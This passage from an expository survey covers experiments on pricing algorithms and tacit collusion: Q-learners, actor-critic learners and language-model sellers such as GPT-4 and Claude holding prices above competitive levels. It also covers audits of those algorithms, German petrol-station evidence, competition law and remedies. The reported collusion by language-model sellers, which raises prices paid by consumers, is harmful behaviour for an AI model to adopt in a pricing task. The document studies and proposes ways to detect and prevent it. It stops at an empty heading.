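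A known last round is another useful test, because cooperation there can't bring future reward. Dal Bó and Fréchette describe an experiment by Reuben and Suetens in which people could choose one move to play if the round was the last and another if it wasn't. They cooperated less in the last round, and few cooperated there even when they knew that their partner was cooperating. In a separate survey, most participants said their main motive was to earn the most points in the long run. Much of people's cooperation in repeated games is therefore strategic. An ordinary Q-learner has no separate disposition to cooperate that could be measured, because except when it explores at random, it takes whichever move has the higher estimated value.

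An experimenter can isolate joint dynamics by keeping the learning rule and changing only how the players meet or adapt. For example, Wolfe and Plotkin's populations defected when all the learning rates were equal and reciprocated when the rates varied around the same average, though no learner had become better at working out the game.

In *Human and Algorithmic Cooperation*, Blonski, Eibelshäuser and colleagues (2024) replaced human opponents with learning algorithms that either imitated people or maximised profit, and found that people's cooperation depended on which kind they faced. A cooperation rate therefore partly reflects the partner it was measured against.

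A language model that Piche and colleagues trained could largely play tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma when a prompt told it to, but it drifted into permanent defection when it trained on its own payoffs against a copy of itself. The defection resulted from how the two players learned together, so it would have been a misleading measure of what either could do.

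## Pricing algorithms and whether they learn to retaliate

Two competing sellers face a form of the prisoner's dilemma, in which charging a high price is cooperating and undercutting is defecting. A seller that undercuts a high-priced rival takes some of its customers and earns more in that round, but if both charge low prices, both earn less than they would at high prices. Economists call it tacit collusion when sellers keep prices above the competitive level without any agreement or communication.

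Calvano and colleagues simulated a market of this kind, in which each unit costs 1 to make. The two products are similar but not identical, and customers can also buy neither. If each seller picks its most profitable price for a single round, given the other's price, both charge about 1.473, the competitive price. Their joint profit is highest when both charge about 1.925, the monopoly price. If these were the only two prices available, the sellers would earn the following amounts per round, with Seller 1's profit first.

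| | Seller 2 charges 1.925 | Seller 2 charges 1.473 |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller 1 charges 1.925** | 0.337, 0.337 | 0.118, 0.368 |
| **Seller 1 charges 1.473** | 0.368, 0.118 | 0.223, 0.223 |

When sellers have more prices to choose from, the most profitable way to undercut a rival charging 1.925 is to charge about 1.66, which earns 0.412. If both sellers used grim trigger, neither would gain by undercutting as long as the discount factor was above about 0.4.

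### Learning to price with 3,375 estimates

The sellers in the experiment were Q-learners that remembered the last round. Each chose among 15 evenly spaced prices, from just below the competitive price to just above the monopoly price. The last round had 15 × 15 = 225 possible outcomes, so each learner kept 225 × 15 = 3,375 estimates. There are about 10²⁶⁴ possible rules for choosing a price after each of those outcomes. In the prisoner's dilemma, a learner that remembers one round keeps eight estimates and has 16 possible rules.

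In the main experiment, the learning rate was 0.15 and the discount factor was 0.95. Each estimate started at what that price would earn against a rival that always chose prices at random. The learners chose at random in every round at first, in about 67% of rounds after 100,000 rounds, and in about 2% after a million. Through random choices alone, a learner tried each price in each situation about 20 times. Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions and stopped each one when neither learner's preferred price had changed in any situation for 100,000 rounds.

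The measure of success was profit gain, which is 0 at the competitive profit and 1 at the monopoly profit, and it averaged 0.85. The collusion index uses prices instead of profits. If both sellers charge 1.78, the collusion index is about 0.68 and the profit gain is about 0.87, because profits change little as prices approach the monopoly level.

The result held when Calvano and colleagues varied the learning rate and the speed at which exploration faded, with the average profit gain staying between 0.7 and 0.9. The gain was 0.64 with three sellers and 0.56 with four. In about a third of the main experiment's sessions, prices ended in a repeating cycle instead of settling at fixed values.

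The profit gain also fell when retaliation could no longer support high prices. It dropped to 0.16 when the discount factor was 0.35, and it was small when the learners had no memory. Asker and colleagues got a different result with memoryless algorithms that started with implausibly high estimates. Calvano and colleagues concluded that their learners could find the competitive price when it was the only equilibrium, so the high prices in the other cases must come from more sophisticated strategies.

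### The forced price cut

To find out what those strategies were, Calvano and colleagues took each pair's learned rules and forced one seller to cut its price for a single round, to the level that would earn it the most in that round given the rival's current price. Both sellers then followed their learned rules again. The rival cut its own price in the next round, and both prices climbed back to their earlier levels, usually within five to seven rounds.

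Suppose both sellers charge 1.78, so that each earns about 0.32 a round. One seller's best cut is to about 1.62, which earns it 0.35 for one round. The rival then drops to about 1.54 on average. If the first seller also charges about 1.54, each earns 0.25 in that round, so the first seller loses more than twice what it gained from the cut. On average, the seller that made the cut lost 3% to 4% of its discounted profit, and more than 95% of the cuts were unprofitable.

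Calvano and colleagues saw two signs that the algorithms were punishing price cuts and not just returning to their usual prices after a disturbance. After a small forced cut, both sellers cut their prices further, whereas a simple return would have brought prices back up. The seller that had made the cut also kept its price low in the next round, even though its rival's last price had been high, as a seller expecting a price war would. Across learning settings, harsher responses were associated with higher profits, with a correlation of 0.76.

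None of the pairs used grim trigger, which exploration undermines here just as it does in the prisoner's dilemma.

### Sellers that take turns

In 2008 Waltman and Kaymak found that Q-learners in a simulated market restricted their output, which raises prices. But the learners restricted output even more when they had no memory and gave no weight to the future, so retaliation could not explain the result.

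In *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion*, Klein (2020) studied a market in which two Q-learners take turns setting prices. Prices run from 0 to 1 in steps of one sixth, production costs nothing, and the cheaper seller gets all the customers. A seller sees only its rival's current price, so it needs just 7 × 7 = 49 estimates.

After training, Klein held each seller's rule fixed and calculated the best possible reply to it, including plans that would lead the rival into situations it no longer visited. In 667 of 1,000 runs, both sellers were already making their best reply and earning more than the competitive profit. In 241 of those runs, profits had reached the monopoly level. When a seller in those 241 runs was forced to cut its price, prices spiraled down and the seller lost more than it had gained from the cut. Prices then jumped back up.

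With smaller price steps of 1/24, almost no run ended with both sellers making their best reply. Instead, the sellers undercut each other little by little until one jumped back to a high price and the cycle began again. Average profits were still above the competitive level, but the same seller always made the costly jump and the other took advantage of it.

### Other explanations for the pattern

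In the economic sense, a response to a price cut counts as punishment only if the sellers' rules set prices to keep to, respond to departures from those prices, and make departing unprofitable. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) describes several earlier studies that tried to distinguish such a scheme from other causes of the same response to a price cut.

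Abada and Lambin simulated Q-learners in a market modelled on energy trading, where sellers can also buy and store the product, and again found prices above the competitive level. They attributed these prices to fading exploration. As Meylahn and Schäfer summarise their argument, the apparent rewards and punishments may be by-products of how the algorithms learn. As exploration fades, two learners visit fewer situations. Their responses in the other situations rest on old estimates that are never corrected, many of them from a time when both were pricing almost at random. However, reciprocity does not require fading exploration, since Q-learners that never stop exploring can spend most of their time in win-stay, lose-shift. That result is for a game with two moves, where a learner can revisit all four situations often.

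Epivent and Lambin (2024) forced a seller to raise its price instead of cutting it. The rival responded with the same kind of price war that follows a cut, even though the rise had only brought the rival more customers. When Epivent and Lambin moved the range of available prices below the competitive level, the sellers also punished moves up towards that level. They accept that a rule of punishing price rises can be part of an equilibrium, but point out that nobody has documented a human cartel that follows one.

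A further objection comes from *Artificial Collusion* (den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2026), which finds that a forced price cut can be followed by a price war, a return to high prices and a loss for the seller that made the cut, even if the two sellers' pricing rules are not an equilibrium. As a simple example, suppose that in a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, Player 1 always cooperates and Player 2 uses Forgiver, which defects only after it has cooperated with a defector. At δ = 0.95, Player 1 has three options to compare.

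| Player 1's plan | Payoffs by round | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate in every round | 3, 3, 3, 3, … | 60 |
| Defect once, then cooperate | 5, 0, 3, 3, … | 59.2 |
| Defect in every round | 5, 1, 5, 1, … | 61.0 |

If Player 1 were forced to defect once, Player 2 would retaliate once, both would return to cooperation, and Player 1 would lose, so cheating would appear not to pay. Yet Player 1 could gain by defecting all the time. To rule this out, an experimenter has to check every possible deviation. Den Boer and colleagues did this for two prices, but with 15 prices there are too many rules to check.

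In *Artificial Collusion*, den Boer and colleagues also object that Q-learning finds collusive equilibria too slowly to matter to the firm. At a discount factor of 0.95, profits 100 rounds ahead are weighted at less than 1% of current profits, while the learners in the original experiment needed hundreds of thousands of rounds. Both firms must also commit to the same algorithm with the same settings and start at the same moment, even though the first alternative pricing rule the researchers tried did better.

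The remaining objection comes from tests that rematch trained sellers. Calvano and colleagues paired sellers with partners from other sessions and let them keep learning without random exploration. The profit gain fell from 0.85 to about 0.2, then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original training time. Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022) repeated the test with 20 prices and learning switched off, and prices fell to the competitive level on average. The researchers attributed this to overfitting, with each rule suited only to the partner it had trained with.

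High prices did persist after rematching in their experiments when each seller could remember only its own last price. But such a seller can't see whether its rival has undercut it, so it can't retaliate. So passing a rematching test isn't enough to show reciprocity either.

### The October 2026 audit

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso applied all these kinds of tests to the same set of trained sellers. They trained 1,024 pairs for two million rounds each in the market that Calvano and colleagues used, then switched off learning and exploration. The average collusion index was 0.67, so the tests started from about the same level of collusion as in the original experiment.

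It also reproduced the response to a forced price cut. The rival lowered its price in 1,013 pairs, and prices returned to their earlier path in 98% of pairs. The cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs. On average, the firm that cut its price gained 0.035 in profit in the first round and lost 0.208 in discounted profit afterwards.

A forced price rise had almost the same effect. In 960 pairs the rival lowered its price, from 1.78 to about 1.51 on average. This makes the further price cuts that Calvano and colleagues observed after small deviations weaker evidence of learned retaliation. If a rule sets a low price after nearly any unfamiliar pair of prices, a small deviation will also lead to a large cut, whether or not the algorithm learned that the cut discourages undercutting.

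Lopes de Moraes and De Losso treat the return to high prices as the central issue. Two sellers who follow fixed rules and can face only 225 situations must eventually repeat one, and from then on they cycle. In 914 of the 1,024 pairs, there was only one cycle or resting point, so the sellers returned to it from every starting situation. Pairs with randomly filled tables returned to their earlier prices in 70% of trials and took about 14 rounds, while the trained pairs returned in 99% and took about five. A return to the old prices is therefore weak evidence of a punishment scheme.

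Sellers that return to the same prices from every situation may still have learned to retaliate. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players using win-stay, lose-shift return to mutual cooperation from any of the four situations, and they also punish defection. Calvano and colleagues found that 92% of their sessions returned to the same prices from every situation, and took this as a sign that the sellers had learned to restart cooperation. Because this result is consistent with both retaliation and its absence, settling the disagreement requires testing whether deviating is profitable.

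As part of the audit, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also paired each of the 2,048 sellers with a different partner, a program that played grim trigger, starting from high prices. The program would have kept its price high for as long as the seller did. Within four rounds, 77% of the sellers undercut it and never returned to high prices, whereas a tit-for-tat player would have kept its price high.

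Rematching the sellers with one another cut the average collusion index from 0.669 to 0.134. The index fell about as far, to 0.138, between sellers whose original pairs had settled on the same price. The sellers therefore lacked compatible ways of getting back to a shared price from other situations, and the drop was not only due to their having learned different prices.

These results show that the trained sellers do not apply a general rule such as tit-for-tat to new partners. They are weaker evidence of how sellers behave within the original pair. A new partner leads a seller into situations it rarely encountered late in training, so some of its price cuts may come from poorly learned entries in its table. Cooperation that depends on a particular partner can also involve real retaliation, as it did for the evolved strategies that cooperated only after a handshake.

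Lopes de Moraes and De Losso wrote two punishing rules by hand in the same table format the learners used, with 225 situations and 15 prices. One charged the competitive price after any round in which the rival had priced below a threshold, and stopped punishing when the rival raised its price again. The other punished forever, using its own last price as a record that the punishment had begun. Both worked as intended, so the table was large enough for a learner to represent either kind of retaliation, and its size was not the obstacle.

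### One price cut or a complete plan

The audit's most damaging result is that most sellers could have earned more by deviating from their own rules. Once a partner's rule is fixed, its next price depends only on the last round, so a seller's best plan can be calculated across the 225 possible situations. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso did this for every seller and found that the best plan earned 17.5% more discounted profit on average than the seller's own rule, and up to 94% more. Only 124 of the 2,048 sellers were already making their best reply, and only one pair had two such sellers.

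This seems to contradict the original experiment, in which both sellers were playing a best response along their usual path of prices in about half of the sessions. The average loss from not doing so was only 0.2%. Calvano and colleagues concluded that no opponent, however clever, could exploit the trained algorithms by much.

Part of the gap comes from how the pairs were trained. The audited pairs trained for a fixed time and restarted from random prices every 10,000 rounds, while the original pairs played without restarts until their rules were stable. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso therefore trained five more pairs by the original stopping rule. The one-round cut was unprofitable in all five, and the best plan gained 10.4% on average. Five pairs are too few for a precise average, but they suggest that longer training reduces the gain without removing it.

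The rest of the gap arises because the two methods test different deviations. In the forced-price-cut test, the seller deviates once and then returns to its learned rule. That rule may respond badly to the price war, for instance by keeping the price low for longer than necessary. In the audit's calculation, the seller can respond to the price war in the most profitable way and deviate again whenever that is profitable. The Forgiver example is similar, since defecting once loses money but defecting in every round gains money.

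Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the 0.2% figure also measures only a single improved choice, after which the seller follows its old rule. Calvano and colleagues' description fits this reading, because they say they solved a system of linear equations. That gives the value of following a fixed rule, whereas finding the best plan requires choosing the highest value in every situation.

Checking single choices can rule out every profitable plan, but only if the check covers all the situations a plan could reach. Calvano and colleagues reported that their sellers rarely made best replies in all 225 situations, and that the average loss was just under 2%. If that loss was also measured one choice at a time, a plan that changes many choices could gain much more. At a discount factor of 0.95, a plan that gains 1% of total discounted profit from its choice in every round gains 20% altogether.

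Two Q-learners that have stopped exploring will not discover a complicated deviation, so their prices can stay high even when such a deviation would be more profitable. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso compare this to a self-confirming equilibrium, in which each player is right about what happens on the usual path and never tests its beliefs about anything else. But a competitor that studied the algorithm, or trained a new one against it, could find the deviation, so these prices are less secure than prices protected by a credible threat.

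### The case for genuine collusion

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues answered some of the earlier criticism in *Algorithmic Collusion: Genuine or Spurious?* (2023). According to Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, the paper calls high prices spurious if the algorithms have not learned that undercutting would be profitable, as happens when they start with very optimistic estimates. It classifies the prices in the group's 2020 experiment as genuine collusion because of how the algorithms responded to forced price cuts and because profits fall when the algorithms give future profits less weight.

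Prices fall a long way when a lower discount factor makes future profits count for less. This is good evidence that expected future losses play some part in keeping prices high, because there would be less reason for such a large fall if high prices came only from failed experiments with undercutting. The audit doesn't overturn this evidence, because its main tests all used a discount factor of 0.95. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also don't dispute that the response makes a simple price cut unprofitable. By the standard of the 2023 classification, they consider the collusion genuine with respect to a single cut but spurious with respect to the best plan.

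Another defence is that learners that use a table of 3,375 estimates learn poorly, and that better ones might learn real retaliation sooner. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, tested this with soft actor-critic learners in the same market. Each learner has two neural networks, a critic that estimates how profitable each price is in each situation and an actor that chooses prices with high estimates. The learner also gets a reward for keeping some randomness in its prices, so it can explore more where it is less certain.

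These learners can charge any price within a range instead of choosing from a list, and what they learn about one price also changes their estimates for similar prices. They maximise average profit per round without discounting the future. Frick trained 100 pairs for 50,000 rounds each, about a twentieth of the number that Q-learners typically need. If prices change every hour, 50,000 rounds still take nearly six years.

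The profit gain averaged only about 0.3 and ranged from 0.1 to 0.6. Sellers that picked prices at random would have gained about 0.4, so high profits alone would prove little here. Frick therefore forced each seller in turn to cut its price for one round, with learning switched off. The cut was unprofitable in 36% of these tests. Where it was profitable, the gain was usually on the order of hundredths of a percent when averaged over 100 rounds.

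When the cut lost money, the rival lowered its price for one round, and the two sellers then raised their prices together in small steps. Frick likens the rules to tit-for-tat because each seller charges a low price when the other's price is low and a high price when it is high. In one pair that Frick examined closely, prices returned to a high level after small deviations but settled permanently near the competitive level after large ones. This behaviour is more orderly than that of the audited Q-learners, whose responses varied erratically from one situation to the next.

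The share of unprofitable cuts did not rise steadily with training. It was 41% after 10,000 rounds, when prices were still close to the competitive level, 29% after 30,000, and 36% at the end. Near the competitive price, a cut gains little even if the rival never retaliates, so an unprofitable cut is evidence of punishment only when prices are well above that level. The detailed price paths come only from the cases that passed the test, so they can't show how reliably the algorithms learn to retaliate.

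Frick also repeated the price cut for five rounds. Of the deviations that were unprofitable when they lasted one round, 83% were still unprofitable when they lasted five. This is a stronger check than a single cut, but it fixes the deviating seller's price in advance, while the audit searched for the best plan. Nobody has yet published that search, or a rematching test, for these learners.

Algorithms that learn faster don't always learn to retaliate. When Frick used the policy-gradient method PPO instead, the profit gain passed 0.8 after about 5,000 rounds. Those sellers charged high prices whatever their rival did, so a rival could have profited by undercutting them.

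### Applying the three tests

The table shows how the pricing experiments do on the three tests for discovered reciprocity. The third test, whether deviating would lose money, has two columns because the answer depends on which deviation is considered.

| Experiment | Prices or profits above the competitive level? | Does the rival respond to a cut? | Does a one-round cut lose money? | Does every other plan fail to gain? |
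|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klein, 7 prices | Yes | Yes, in the monopoly-profit runs tested | Yes, in those runs | In 667 of 1,000 runs |
| Klein, 25 prices | Yes, with price cycles | Sellers keep undercutting each other | Not reported | Almost never |
| Calvano and colleagues | Yes | Yes | In over 95% of cases | Disputed |
| Lopes de Moraes and De Losso | Yes | In 99% of pairs | In 92% of pairs | In 1 of 1,024 pairs |
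| Frick | Yes, modestly | Yes, where the cut loses money | In 36% of tests | Not tested |

The algorithms clearly pass the first test. On the second, the Q-learners' high prices depend on what the rival does. If the rival cuts its price, they lower theirs in the next round, which is retaliation in a limited sense. But they also lower their price when the rival raises its own, so they respond to any disturbance rather than specifically to defection.

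The experiments differ most on the third test. Klein's learners with seven prices provide the strongest evidence that pricing algorithms can discover effective retaliation from their own profits. Undercutting would win a seller the whole market for a round, yet in two thirds of the runs neither seller could gain by switching to any other plan. The Q-learners with 15 prices learned responses that deter a simple price cut, but almost none of the audited pairs would deter a seller that could plan ahead.

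The number of situations probably explains much of this difference. A learner with 49 estimates can try every price against every rival price many times, including during price wars, but one with 3,375 gets far less experience of each situation, mostly while its rival is still pricing largely at random. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso held training at two million rounds and increased the number of prices from 15 to 200, the collusion index fell from 0.64 to 0.23. Calvano and colleagues, who trained until the rules were stable, still found a profit gain of 0.7 with 100 prices. So more training can keep prices high when there are many prices to choose from, but neither experiment tested whether it also produces retaliation that a well-planned deviation can't beat.

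## Consequences for real markets and competition law

In a simulated market, an experimenter knows the competitive price, can read each seller's pricing rule and can force a price cut to see how the rival responds. Researchers and regulators studying a real market usually see little more than the prices, which might be high because of learned retaliation, failed experiments with undercutting, an ordinary cartel or a change in costs. The best evidence so far comes from comparing markets where sellers adopted pricing software with markets where they didn't.

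### German petrol stations

Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017 and price-disclosure rules produce detailed data. Nobody publishes which stations use the software, so the researchers inferred it from sudden changes in behaviour. Two of them, Clark and Ershov (2023), explain the method in a summary also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. The researchers measured how often a station changed its price each day, how fast it reacted to competitors, and how strongly its prices responded to crude oil prices and to local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these four measures changed abruptly within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations qualified, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017, when vendors were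 promoting the software.

Stations that adopt pricing software may differ from the rest in ways that also affect their profits. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, assuming that head offices helped pay for the software. Adoption raised margins by roughly 15%, but not at stations without local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted the software. According to Clark and Ershov, margins were then almost 40% higher than in markets where no station had adopted it. An earlier working paper by Assad and colleagues put the rise at 28% in markets with two stations.

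The software raised margins at stations with competitors but not at stations without them. If it had worked only by predicting demand better, both groups should have gained. This is good evidence that the software weakened competition, but it can't show how.

Where every station had adopted algorithmic pricing, a station became more likely to cut its price immediately after a competitor did. Its response to price rises did not change, whereas the Q-learners that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso audited cut their prices after a rise as well. A fast response makes undercutting less profitable, because the cheaper station keeps its extra customers only until the other reacts. In the repeated game, this is equivalent to shorter rounds and a discount factor closer to 1. But a station that did not intend to punish a competitor would also match a price cut to avoid losing customers. To identify punishment,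 one would need to know whether stations cut prices further than their short-run interest required, which depends on costs and demand as well as prices.

The data also don't show which software the stations used. If all the stations in a town bought the same program, it might have coordinated their prices by pooling their data, with no learning between rivals. If they used separate programs, those might have learned to retaliate, or might have overrated high prices because their estimates rose and fell together, as happens with learners that have no memory. Any of these three explanations could account for a rise that occurs only where every station adopts the software.

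The Q-learners in the simulations may also be a poor model of this software. They need hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn, but a station that changes its price every hour gets fewer than 9,000 rounds a year. Clark and Ershov report that commercial programs start by training on historical prices, sales and costs.

### Language models as sellers

A language model can set prices without any training in the market. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024, updated August 2026), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer put pairs of GPT-4 sellers in the market that Calvano and colleagues had built for Q-learners. Each seller received the prices of the last 100 rounds and its own sales and profits, and could leave notes for itself. It was not given the demand formula or told that its rival was a computer program. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit and didn't mention collusion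 or retaliation.

The researchers compared two versions of the instructions, each in 21 runs of 300 rounds. The first told the seller not to "take actions which undermine profitability". The second stated that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". Prices were above the competitive level of 1.47 under both versions. They averaged 1.69 under the second and were substantially higher under the first, sometimes above the monopoly price of 1.92. When asked, models given the first version also responded that lower prices sell more, so the difference came from emphasis rather than information.

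A newer model behaved similarly. In February 2026 Fish and colleagues ran the first version with GPT-5.2, set to reason at length. The average price was 1.79 and the median 1.72, and profits were a little under halfway from the competitive level to the monopoly level.

#### Fear of price wars

Fish and colleagues also asked whether the sellers kept prices high because they expected retaliation. Of the 88,419 sentences in the sellers' plans, 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of these were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. About 60% of those 221 came from sellers given the first version of the instructions.

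A model's stated reasons may not be why it acts, so the researchers tested whether writing about price wars affects the prices it sets. They returned to an early round, replaced a seller's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, erased its other notes and let it choose a price again. Over 3,024 such trials, prices rose by an average of 0.039. When the inserted sentence recommended undercutting instead, prices fell by 0.038, so erasing the notes can't explain both results. The stated fear of price wars influences prices, but the effect is small compared with the 0.45 gap between the competitive and monopoly prices.

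The sellers' responses to each other were also mild. With the first version of the instructions, when one seller's price was 0.10 lower, the other's was about 0.01 lower in the next round. With the second version, the response was about a fifth as large. Fish and colleagues consider this consistent with reward and punishment, but such a response would be too weak to deter undercutting. Suppose both sellers charge 1.78 and one drops to 1.62 for a single round. That seller gains about 0.03 in the profit units used for the Q-learners. If the rival responds at the stronger of the two rates and its price then recovers gradually, the first seller loses less than 0.02 in later rounds. However, these response rates were estimated from prices that the sellers chose themselves, and the sellers might respond more strongly to a large, sudden cut.

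In another test, sellers were told to prefer earlier profits to later ones. If fear of future losses kept prices up, this might have lowered them, but the average price fell only from 1.689 to 1.685, and the sellers' plans even mentioned price wars more often than before. The instruction was vague, however, since any discount factor below 1 satisfies it.

#### Markets with different models

In most of these experiments, both sellers use the same model, as real competitors might. *LLM Collusion* (Cao and Hu, 2026) analyses in theory how relying on the same model can make collusion easier. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) tested what happens when the models differ. Four sellers competed for 200 rounds, with a competitive price of 1.33 and a monopoly price of 2.05. Lee used inexpensive models from four developers, set to reason as little as possible, and ran each combination of models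 20 times. The table shows eight of the 11 combinations.

| Sellers | Profit gain | Average price | Runs in which prices settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 | 19 |
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 | 14 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 | 14 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 | 16 |
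| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 | 5 |

The GPT sellers earned less than competitive profits because their prices drifted so high that customers stopped buying. A regulator who looked only at profits would think this market was competitive, although its customers paid more than a monopolist would have charged. In four of the 20 Gemini-only runs, all the sellers kept their opening price of 3.00. They described this as stable cooperation, even though each earned less than half the competitive profit.

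Mixing models did not reliably lower prices. The average profit gain was 0.31 across all mixed markets and 0.40 across single-model markets, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Gemini always opened at the highest price, and its partners tended to settle at higher prices than they did without it. However, the market with one of each model was clearly less profitable than the average single-model market.

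Once prices had settled, retaliation was uncommon. In the first 30 rounds, Gemini and Claude cut their prices after about half of a rival's new undercuts. After that, Gemini did so 22% of the time and Claude 18%. The early responses may have discouraged later undercutting. Lee also counted any undercut of a cent or more, and larger ones might have provoked retaliation more often. Still, prices stayed high for 170 rounds even though the sellers usually did not respond to small undercuts.

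DeepSeek benefited from this in its markets with Gemini, where it charged an average of 1.79 and Gemini charged 1.85. DeepSeek's profit gain was 0.87 and Gemini's was 0.59. In the markets with two models, DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and all three more than GPT. Lee expects the ranking to change as developers release new models, but the pattern raises a lasting legal problem, because the seller whose model raised prices gained little from doing so, while the seller that gained most had followed with prices just below.

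### Why the law has trouble with independent learning

Competition law generally forbids agreements between competitors, not high prices. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade. Article 101 of the EU treaty covers agreements and "concerted practices", and UK law has an equivalent rule. If two firms separately install learning software and the software then settles on high prices, the firms have not made an agreement. Clark and Ershov concluded in 2023 that adopting such software independently would not break the law in most jurisdictions.

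Authorities look for communication rather than high prices because it is hard to prove that collusion caused a high price, and because the rules people follow when they collude are in their heads. The second reason is weaker for algorithms, because an investigator can inspect or run the code. Some economists, including Joseph Harrington, have therefore suggested that authorities should target the pricing rules themselves.

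A ban on rules that punish price cuts would require courts to decide whether an algorithm's price drop is punishment, which researchers still dispute even for simulated Q-learners. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso argue that without a real punishment scheme, it is harder to treat two algorithms as if they had made an agreement.

Intent is no easier to establish. In October 2024, Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether using it to help set prices would lead them to collude with other sellers, and the answer was no. A shopkeeper who asked the same question could act in good faith and still charge collusive prices.

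#### Rivals that share a pricing service

Most lawsuits over pricing software instead concern competitors that use the same service or share data through it. Clark and Ershov count more than 20 lawsuits filed in 2022 and 2023 against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. A similar case, filed in January 2023, accused Las Vegas hotel operators of coordinating room rates through software called Rainmaker. In these "hub-and-spoke" claims, the software company is the hub and its customers are the spokes.

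The US Justice Department sued RealPage in August 2024, alleging that competing landlords agreed to give the company private data about their rents, which its software used to make recommendations to all of them. Existing law can apply to an agreement to share data, whether or not the software learns anything. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (Sivachandran and Paleja, 2026) instead presents the case as one of algorithms that learned cartel-like behaviour from profits.

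By the end of 2025, US courts and legislatures had dealt mainly with shared software:

- **The Las Vegas case.** In August 2025 a federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, upheld the dismissal of the claim in *Gibson v. Cendyn*. It held that the hotels had not restrained trade merely because each had licensed the same pricing software.
- **RealPage.** In November 2025 the Justice Department proposed a settlement that would stop the company from using competitors' current private data to recommend rents.
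- **California.** AB 325, which took effect in January 2026, defines a common pricing algorithm as one that two or more people use and that draws on competitors' data. It prohibits using one as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, or coercing others to adopt the prices it recommends.
- **New York.** A law passed in 2025 targets software that gathers rental data from several landlords and recommends rents to them.

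None of these directly addresses separate algorithms that learn to keep prices high. Two shops that ask the same language model for prices, and tell it what the other charges, might be using a common pricing algorithm under California's definition. A claimant would still have to show a conspiracy or coercion.

European authorities have kept the same distinction. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, a firm is responsible for its pricing algorithm as it would be for an employee. This makes the firm liable for an unlawful practice, but there must still be an agreement or concerted practice. In the UK, an expert panel on digital competition said in 2019 that the legal approach might have to change if further evidence showed algorithms coordinating by themselves. In 2018, Germany's Monopolies Commission had suggested two possible reforms if such evidence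 emerged. One would require firms to prove that their algorithm had not contributed to an infringement, and the other would extend liability to the software's suppliers.

Firms may also be questioned more closely about software they don't understand. Fish and colleagues quote a 2026 speech by Daniel Glad, a senior criminal antitrust official at the US Justice Department: "'The model did it' is not compliance." Glad was describing what a serious compliance programme requires. He did not propose to make tacit collusion illegal.

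### Remedies

Whether a remedy works depends on what is keeping prices high. If something other than retaliation is the cause, testing algorithms for retaliation will miss the problem, and penalising retaliation during training will do little by itself. Remedies that act on prices, profits or competition don't depend on retaliation being the cause.

#### Auditing an algorithm's behaviour

Clark and Ershov suggest that regulators could test an algorithm in simulated markets before a firm uses it, and flag it if it punishes price cuts. The test would miss sellers that have no memory of past prices, since they can't retaliate. It might also flag a seller that lowers its price only to keep its customers.

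Jason Hartline and colleagues propose a different audit, which checks records of past prices for swap regret, the extra profit a seller would have earned by replacing one price with another. If both sellers in the two-seller market charge 1.78, either could earn about 10% more in that round by charging 1.62 instead. A seller that passes up this gain round after round fails the audit.

This test works whatever the reason for the high price. A seller that keeps its price high to avoid retaliation fails, and so does one that has never learned that undercutting is profitable. The GPT sellers in Lee's experiment, which priced themselves out of the market, would also fail. However, the auditor needs good estimates of costs and demand, and Sivachandran and Paleja point out that such audits detect collusion but do not prevent it.

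#### Training that removes retaliation

Sivachandran and Paleja's own method, CURB, changes how a Q-learner is trained. It sorts the rival's recent prices into high and low, then compares the prices the learner charges after each kind. It measures the difference by total variation distance, which is 0 if the learner charges each price equally often in both cases and 1 if it never charges the same price in both. For example, if a seller uses only two prices, and charges the high one 90% of the time after a high rival price and 40% of the time after a low one, the distance is 0.5. CURB multiplies this distance by a weight λ and subtracts the result from the learner's profit in each round. With λ = 0.2, the penalty in this example is 0.1, about a third of each seller's profit at collusive prices.

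Sivachandran and Paleja proved that if λ is large enough, two learners cannot settle on an equilibrium sustained by punishment. But both could still learn to keep charging high prices regardless of what the other does. CURB therefore also gives each learner made-up experiences in which it cuts its price and the rival doesn't retaliate, which raises its estimate of what undercutting earns.

In the market that Calvano and colleagues used, the average profit gain fell from 0.88 to 0.003 with λ = 0.2. The penalty alone only partly reduced collusion, and the made-up experiences alone had little effect. The theorem doesn't explain this drop, because it requires λ to be at least as large as the range of profits a seller can make in a round, which is about 0.33 in this market.

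The result also doesn't prove that retaliation had kept prices high, because the made-up experiences correct even a learner that has only failed to discover that undercutting is profitable. A learner with no memory already has a distance of 0, so the penalty would not affect it. Sivachandran and Paleja acknowledge that they don't know whether their signal would be useful where collusion depends on something other than punishment.

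The penalty can also discourage ordinary competition. A seller that chose the most profitable price for each round alone would charge less when its rival charged less, and so incur the penalty. CURB also requires access to the training process, which a shop that rents a language model doesn't have.

#### Intervening on language-model sellers

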